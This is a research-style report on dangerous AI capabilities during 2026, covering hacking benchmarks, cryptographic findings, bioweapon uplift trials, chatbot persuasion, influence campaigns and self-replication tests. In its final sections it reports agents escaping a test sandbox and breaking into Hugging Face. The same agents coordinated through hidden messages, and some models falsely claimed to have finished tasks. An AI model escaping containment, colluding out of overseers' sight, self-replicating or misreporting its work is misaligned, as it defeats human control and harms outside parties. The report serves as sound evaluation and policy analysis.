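The simplest tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, sets them at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

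ExploitBench focuses on the second stage. It gives a model descriptions of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and leaves the standard protections on. The model earns marks for each of 16 increasing degrees of control, and full marks if it can run arbitrary code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) still counted ExploitBench among the tests hard enough to separate the best models. Less than three months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%.

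Some of those 41 flaws had been public for a while, so Astra might have read about them in training. To reduce this problem, OpenAI also tested Astra on flaws that became public between June and August 2026, plus two that were still secret. Eatransform's *OpenAIのGPT-6 Astra、脆弱性の攻撃コード化ベンチマークで満点100%を記録* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Memorization therefore can't explain the whole improvement.

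A harder test, ExploitGym, uses 898 flaws from V8, the Linux operating system and other programs. OpenAI's security model GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% in November, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). The test's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an attacker to take full control. If the share is 65%, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about three quarters of the flaws it could have.

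None of these tests requires a model to move through a network. The AI Security Institute builds simulated networks with many machines, called "cyber ranges", to test this.

| Range | What it simulates | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network; 32 steps | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so |
| Cooling Tower | A network that includes industrial control systems | Mythos Preview failed at first; a later version finished 3 of 10 attempts |
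| Zero Energy | A network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol never finished; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run |

The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Models got further when they could use more compute per attempt, and the institute expected this to continue beyond the limit it had set. A model's score therefore depends partly on how much compute the tester allows.

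Solving Zero Energy is more impressive because the models had to find routes that the network's designers had not put there. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance since April. The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

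The test does not show that the same model could break into any company for $50. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so a member of the public would get much less help. Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the simulated network. The lack of a security team matters most, because an intruder who sets off alarms in a real company may lose access within minutes instead of being able to keep trying.

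### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its model Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

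Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have the same ability, and wanted the makers of important software to use it first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain widely used software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, so the head start was going to be short.

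Some sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating its model's danger, because calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without disaster. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the sceptics were partly right.

The improvement in exploiting flaws was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the comparisons in which the two models scored about the same used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score.

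The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing had paid for a huge amount of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The most telling case is curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose code other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools.

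Epoch AI thinks defenders benefited mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms can save a lot of work. If a tool reports 100 possible flaws and an expert needs three hours to check each one, the expert spends 15 hours per real flaw when 20 are real, but under four when 80 are. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it could try to build an exploit, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Skill at exploiting flaws therefore helps defenders too, though less directly than it helps attackers.

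Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In August it put the successor model, Mythos 5, into a security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access. Restricting access was a sensible way to give defenders a few months' head start, but it could not stop the ability from becoming common.

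### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most security flaws are mistakes in one program that its makers can fix. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, is different because many programs rely on the same few methods. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto lists bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi among the everyday uses of cryptography. A practical way to break a widely used method could put all of them at risk.

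Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most common method for encrypting stored data.

The December discoveries affect systems in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and are not publishing their methods. They did not say which cryptography is affected. But Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA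 or elliptic curves was at risk, and these protect much of the internet (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Officials were concerned about the discoveries but did not tell people to stop using their banks. On December 2 the NSA, the US agency responsible for codes and codebreaking, and two other agencies announced that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to resist future quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse,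 did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch to post-quantum cryptography quickly.

"No immediate threat" and "switch now" can both be right. Suppose breaking a key takes $2^{112}$ steps and an attacker can do $10^{18}$ steps a second:

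| Discoveries so far | Steps needed | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2^{112}$ | 165 million years |
| One that makes the attack about a million times faster | $2^{92}$ | 157 years |
| A second of the same size | $2^{72}$ | 80 minutes |

These numbers are invented, since only a small circle of people knows how large the real discoveries are. They illustrate how a method can lose nearly all its safety margin and still be safe to use today. Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have a better attack. The NSA's separate advisory warned that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose, and switching methods later can't protect what they have copied.

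Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, while the NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for Britain's most important systems. The companies know exactly what they found, so their hurry is worth taking seriously, but two young software companies can switch much more easily than a health service can. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

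The new methods may not stay safe either. HAWK was a post-quantum design, and two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. Still, the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks AI has become good at this work at a fortunate time, because the world is choosing new methods anyway. In a July comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he argues that the best outcome would be real confidence in the methods that survive. This seems right, provided that people who find weaknesses report them, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

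### Attack and defence

Whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how quickly people install fixes. When a company publishes a fix, it also gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn that hint into an exploit and AI cuts this to one day:

| Time a victim takes to install the fix | Days exposed before AI | Days exposed with AI |
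|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 30 | 59 |
| 7 days | 0 | 6 |
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |

In this example, an organisation that updates its computers weekly used to be safe but no longer is. An AI that writes fixes faster would not help, because the delay is in installing them. Phones and browsers that update themselves are much better protected than hospitals and power companies, which often have to test a fix before they can risk installing it on equipment that people depend on.

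Defenders have lasting advantages. They can search their own code before they publish it, many of them can search at once, and a fix removes the flaw for everyone who installs it. Radar Digital writes that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber identified 81 severe flaws in the Firefox browser. Attackers can no longer use those flaws against anyone with an updated copy.

Besides fixing flaws one at a time, defenders can prove that software has particular security properties. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes work with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that many programs share. Unlike a test, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its stated limits.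 Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a proof would work. This kind of proof used to take a great deal of expert labor. The one for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

The proofs have limits too. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error, but only for inputs up to a set size and for programs that do one thing at a time. Proofs about a library also can't prevent an employee from giving a password to a stranger. Still, proofs could eventually remove whole classes of flaw, which searching for flaws cannot guarantee.

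In the long run, defenders may well gain the advantage, since software has a limited number of flaws and AI can help write new software with fewer of them. The next few years look worse for them. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of those companies sell AI for defence, so they benefit from the alarm. But intelligence agencies had given much the same warning in June, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

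### When anyone can download the model

Restricted access and refusals protect people only while a few companies control all the models that can find and exploit security flaws. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without monitoring and train away its refusals. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. The small drop suggests that hacking skill comes mostly from general skill at programming and reasoning, which companies don't want to remove. Anthropic likewise attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and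 reasoning.

Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*), seven months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. Kimi may still be a worse hacker than Mythos Preview, since a high score on one test is weak evidence of skill at long attacks on whole networks. The gap may be smaller for finding flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, but a patient attacker can run a cheap model many times.

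Defenders can use this kind of lag to estimate roughly how long they have. If open models stay about as far behind as they are now, criminals could have a model at the level of the Zero Energy results, without any safeguards, during 2027.

### How severe the threat is

The best models can now hack well enough to pose a mild threat, such as shutting down several hospitals' computers for a week. That requires breaking into ordinary networks, many of which are poorly defended. Mythos Preview could already do this in a simulation in April, and the Astra models have since broken into a better-defended network. The skill also carries over to real systems. In July, OpenAI's models accidentally broke into the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

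The case for calling the threat severe is weaker. To cause long power cuts across a continent, an attacker would have to control many different systems at once, including industrial equipment, while engineers tried to regain control. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" because it considers very large-scale harm possible. The British government also expects worse. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicted in November that AI-powered attacks would hit the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed years of underinvestment in technology. But an attack on a power station would not necessarily cause a lasting blackout, and the Zero Energy results came from a network that nobody was defending.

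In April the AI Security Institute announced plans for cyber ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. If a model could regularly beat those defenses, and keep control of several networks while people tried to remove it, that ability alone would be close to a severe threat. Until then, the greater worry is many mild attacks at once, because a country that can send experts to three attacked hospitals may not have enough for 300.

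## Helping people do harm: biological weapons and persuasion

A model can carry out an entire hack by itself because everything it needs is on a computer. But it needs someone to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon, and it can swing an election only by persuading voters. Testers therefore have to measure how AI affects what people do, which takes much longer than checking whether an exploit works.

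### Safeguards ahead of the evidence

AI companies first activated their stronger safeguards because of the risk that models could help people make weapons, especially biological ones. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The company's policy required these protections unless a model was clearly below that level of capability. Opus 4's scores had improved so much that Anthropic could no longer rule the capability out, though it had not established that the model had it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the protections in full.

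In July, OpenAI took the same step with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI admitted that it had no "definitive evidence" of such help and called the rating precautionary.

Both companies acted because they were unsure whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon, and that uncertainty is very hard to remove. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real network, but they can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon. A company that waited for proof before acting might not get it until after a disaster.

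Anthropic's main protection is a set of classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's replies and block dangerous ones. They target expert help that spans many steps, because blocking single facts that anyone can look up would achieve little. Anthropic also guards the model's weights with more than 100 security measures, one of which limits how fast data can leave its computers. The weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

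### What expert questions can test

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions specialists wrote about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment has failed. Each question lists several statements, and the model must pick all the true ones and no false ones. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them, according to METR (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra's score as 57.8%, the highest that the biosecurity group SecureBio had seen.

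A model might do well on such questions because the answers were in its training data. To make this less likely, OpenAI asked scientists to write out procedures they had used themselves and had not put online, then to add mistakes for the model to find. The test has 156 questions. Twelve experts with PhDs took it, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% excluding the questions it refused to answer.

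Tests like these were most useful while models failed them, because a company could reasonably argue that a model that knew less than the experts would not add much danger. High scores are harder to interpret. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

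### Novices with and without AI

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring uplift, because it compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet.

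That looks like a large effect, but the groups were small and nobody had to carry out a plan. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested the practical side with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions working with safe substitutes on five tasks that together resemble building a virus.

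The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
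| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| What outside forecasters had expected | 27% | 12% |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Kept cells alive and growing, the core task where AI seemed to help most | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference was only one person, too small to be meaningful. Few people in either group succeeded, which is the more useful result. Forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The METR note, by one of the trial's senior authors, reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

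They were only partly right to do so. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of finishing. By combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). People with AI also got further, with a larger share of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it does little to rule out that they gave some help.

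### Why the tests and the trial disagree

Experts write the questions in a virology test, and they know what to ask. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, people with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to request the right materials. For one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a trained biologist would probably have caught some of those mistakes.

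Novices also don't make full use of the models. In an experiment with written and computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it, but the models alone did even better. In Active Site's laboratory, 40% of the people with AI never gave it a photograph of their work.

Other skills are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a careful hand movement is easier than following a description of one. Over the weeks, people who had AI began to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

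A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants didn't have to hide their work or combine the tasks into one project. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, tried several times to use biological weapons without killing anyone, though its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

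Suppose someone has a 50% chance of learning what to do from the internet, a 5% chance of mastering the practical work and a 10% chance of getting the materials unnoticed. The overall chance is $0.5\times 0.05\times 0.1=0.25\%$. An AI that knew everything but could teach only facts could at most raise the first figure to 100%, which would double the overall chance to 0.5%, however well the AI scored on a virology test. An AI that could coach people through the practical work could increase the risk far more.

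But the trial may also understate the danger. Attackers could take longer than eight weeks and get better at using AI, and today's models are much stronger. Such results go out of date quickly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and others released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The METR note proposes running trials about twice a year, independently of any one release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a frontier AI company, and according to the note, skilled staff are harder to find than money. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of 2026.

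### From novices to experts

Trials of novices could miss the people who most need watching, experts who may lack only one specialist skill. Novices are numerous, but they need help with almost everything. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory had sent them.

Anthropic now tests expert teams too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the company's November system card. Teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult research problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

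By these estimates, the model made experts roughly seven times as fast, but it did not make their plans workable. No team has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but that it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered. Epoch AI found the same weakness in judgement when it tried to automate its office, but here the weakness makes the model less useful to someone planning an attack.

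### What the latest system cards conclude

Anthropic has gone from doubting to nearly accepting that its models could help people make biological weapons that already exist. *Behold Mythos!* reports that in June 2026 the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with an undergraduate's technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make them. By August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, the public version of the same model, outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user.

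Anthropic still judges that its models fall short of the threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, which would normally take rare specialists. But its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described this judgement as less clear than for earlier models. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold in November, but he asks what result would have, and he doubts that this kind of trial will reveal a dangerous model in advance. This is a fair complaint, since a score of "3 out of 10" is only reassuring if someone has decided which score would be alarming.

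OpenAI does set thresholds in advance for its Critical level. It gives a model results from laboratory experiments, many of them unpublished, and asks it to predict other results it has not seen. Astra scored below the threshold for concern on all four current tests, with 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60 on one and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, so a score just below one would mean little.

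Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative than its scores alone. Astra was far better than Sol at hacking, but it scored practically the same on the first of these biology tests and only slightly higher on the second, with 0.45 to Sol's 0.43. One likely reason is that a computer can check an exploit in seconds, while checking a biological prediction requires slower laboratory work. That should slow AI's progress towards new biological weapons, though companies are working hard to make AI useful for medicine, which requires much of the same knowledge.

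Intent is even harder to measure than ability. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked accounts whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days. The users in Anthropic's five case studies were working scientists who had disguised the purpose of their research, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of them meant harm. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one case in which the user wanted help with a grant application. This makes it more likely that the user was an employed scientist than a terrorist, although the employer could still be a state with a weapons programme.

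The public version of Claude therefore has stronger biology safeguards than the version for approved researchers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is sensible while the safeguards work and the best models stay closed, but it does not reduce the risk from open-weight models.

### How well chatbots persuade

Persuasion is much easier to study than biological weapons, because researchers can safely let a chatbot try to change thousands of people's minds. In the largest experiment, published in *Science* in December 2025, Kobi Hackenburg of the AI Security Institute and his colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. People rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people no chatbot had tried to persuade.

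The researchers also estimated what would happen if a developer used every method that made a chatbot more persuasive:

| | Average across the experiment | Tuned for maximum persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | About 9 points | About 16 points |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15 points | 26 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 6 | About 22 |
| Share of those claims that were inaccurate | 16% | About 30% |

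The chatbots persuaded people mainly by filling the conversation with facts and evidence. This also explains why accuracy fell, because a model that makes more claims seems to run out of solid ones. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim ($6\times 0.16$), while one with a chatbot tuned for persuasion contained six or seven ($22\times 0.30$). Someone without time to check the claims would think the chatbot tuned for persuasion was better informed.

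Using personal information to tailor arguments, which many people fear AI will do, made them less than one point more persuasive in this experiment. Extra training mattered much more, and it made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. A propaganda agency would therefore not need a frontier model or personal information about voters.

After a month, between 36% and 42% of the change that GPT-4o had produced remained, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about four.

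Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In an experiment before the 2024 presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that researchers had measured for ordinary political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

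These experiments paid people to take part, whereas a real campaign would have to attract them. Suppose a campaign in a country with 10 million voters gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot, and 3% of those people change their vote. That is $10{,}000{,}000\times 0.02\times 0.03=6{,}000$ votes, which would matter only in a very close election. If 30% of voters talked to the chatbot, it would change 90,000 votes. The main obstacle is therefore getting people's attention, which the owner of a popular chatbot already has.

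### Campaigns in the real world

The campaigns that companies have caught used AI more for paperwork than for conversation. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described two of them in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* and banned the accounts involved.

The Russian campaign tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its fake research centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). These recruits wrote much of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, but they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence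 Operations*, 2026).

Some of the false claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials denied them. OpenAI put the campaign in Category 5 of a six-step scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, the first it had disrupted at that level. The rating is a serious warning about reach, but it does not measure how many people believed the claims. The operators' own reports of success are also poor evidence, because they were writing to a boss.

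In the Iranian campaign, the operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles published in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The articles probably reached far more people than the comments because they appeared in publications that already had an audience and a reputation.

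OpenAI found that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. That may be partly because companies more easily catch campaigns that resemble older ones. Still, earlier evidence suggests that a campaign can reach far more people than it influences. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 US election and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's opinions or votes.

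### Rare disasters and common nuisances

AI-assisted influence campaigns are common, and their measured effects have so far been between a nuisance and a mild threat. Newspapers can retract articles and officials can deny forged documents, although some readers will never see the corrections. A biological attack could also be mild, as the anthrax letters were, but one with a contagious disease could become severe before anyone identified it.

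This difference affects how much past experience should reassure people. Suppose AI doubled the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The expected toll would rise by 1,000 deaths a year. But the chance of getting through ten years without an attack would fall only from 99% to 98%, so people could infer almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether AI had made them less safe. Companies are therefore right to restrict help with biological weapons on much weaker evidence than they would need to restrict help with persuasion.

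The record so far is more informative for persuasion than for biological weapons, because researchers can measure the effects of many past campaigns. But it would be a poor guide to a campaign in which someone secretly changed the political advice given by a chatbot that millions of people already trusted. Such a campaign would already have an audience, and each conversation would be private, so journalists and fact-checkers might never see the claims they needed to correct.

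## Acting beyond its instructions and surviving without human help

A biological attack or a propaganda campaign starts with a person who wants to do harm, but an AI system could also do harm that nobody asked for. How bad that gets depends on whether the system tends to do things its operators have not allowed, and on whether it could keep itself running, by getting money and computers and copying itself, after they tried to shut it down.

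A system that both acted beyond its instructions and survived without human help would be much harder to deal with than one that did only one of these. The WannaCry worm copied itself onto computers around the world, but it did only what its creators had programmed it to do. An AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files has gone beyond its instructions, but its owner can switch it off.

### Could an AI keep itself running?

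The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built the simulated networks for hacking tests, also has a detailed set of tests for this, called *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* divides the problem into four abilities and covers them with 20 families of tasks. AISI tested seven models on it in 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | How the 2025 models did |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money and computers | Open an account with a company that rents out servers | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but failed every identity check |
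| Getting its own weights | Copy a model's weights out of a protected system | Failed against the more realistic defences |
| Copying itself | Set up copies that can set up further copies | Struggled |
| Persisting | Keep control of a network of machines | Struggled to build anything lasting from scratch |

The best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest version of each family, it reached that level in only 9.

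Allowing ten attempts makes the test easier to pass. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which reaches 50% when $p$ is about 6.7%. A model could therefore pass while failing about 14 times out of 15. That success rate may be enough for opening an account, since a model that fails with one company can try another. It is much less useful for stealing weights, because the first failure might alert the security team.

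The institute designed RepliBench to show when a model can't replicate itself. A model that fails some of the steps probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The scores could also be too low, because some models reported finishing tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation.

Later figures are higher. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. On a different test, run by the research group Palisade, results rose from about 6% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, according to the website Live in the Future.

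Opus 4.6, the strongest model in Palisade's test, got its 81% by setting up copies of Qwen, a weaker Chinese model that anyone can download. It wasn't copying its own weights, which are on Anthropic's servers. The two versions of Qwen that did copy their own weights succeeded 33% and 19% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but it will become less so as open-weight models improve, since they don't have to steal their own weights.

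There seems to be no newer breakdown by step, so it is unclear how many of the 2025 failures remain. AISI expected models to pass the identity checks more easily as image generators improved. Frontier companies have presumably also improved the defences around their models' weights.

Even a system that managed every step might not last. Suppose that 100 copies get loose, and that each sets up 0.8 working successors on average before someone finds it and shuts it down. There will be $100/(1-0.8)=500$ copies in total before the population dies out. If each sets up 1.2 successors instead, the population keeps growing, and the tenth generation alone has $100\times 1.2^{10}\approx 619$ copies. A small improvement in the AI, or a little carelessness among companies that rent out computers, could raise the average from 0.8 to 1.2. Such a population would still depend on people for electricity and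 chips, so it would be far from the self-sufficient one that Cotra describes.

In its trends report, which covers models up to October 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being told to. The incidents of 2026 involved different behavior.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the large set of real security flaws, to measure the hacking skill of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The agents had no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents found a way out through a previously unknown flaw, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

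Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered how to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. One agent gave others hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked their own scores to run experiments that would help the group.

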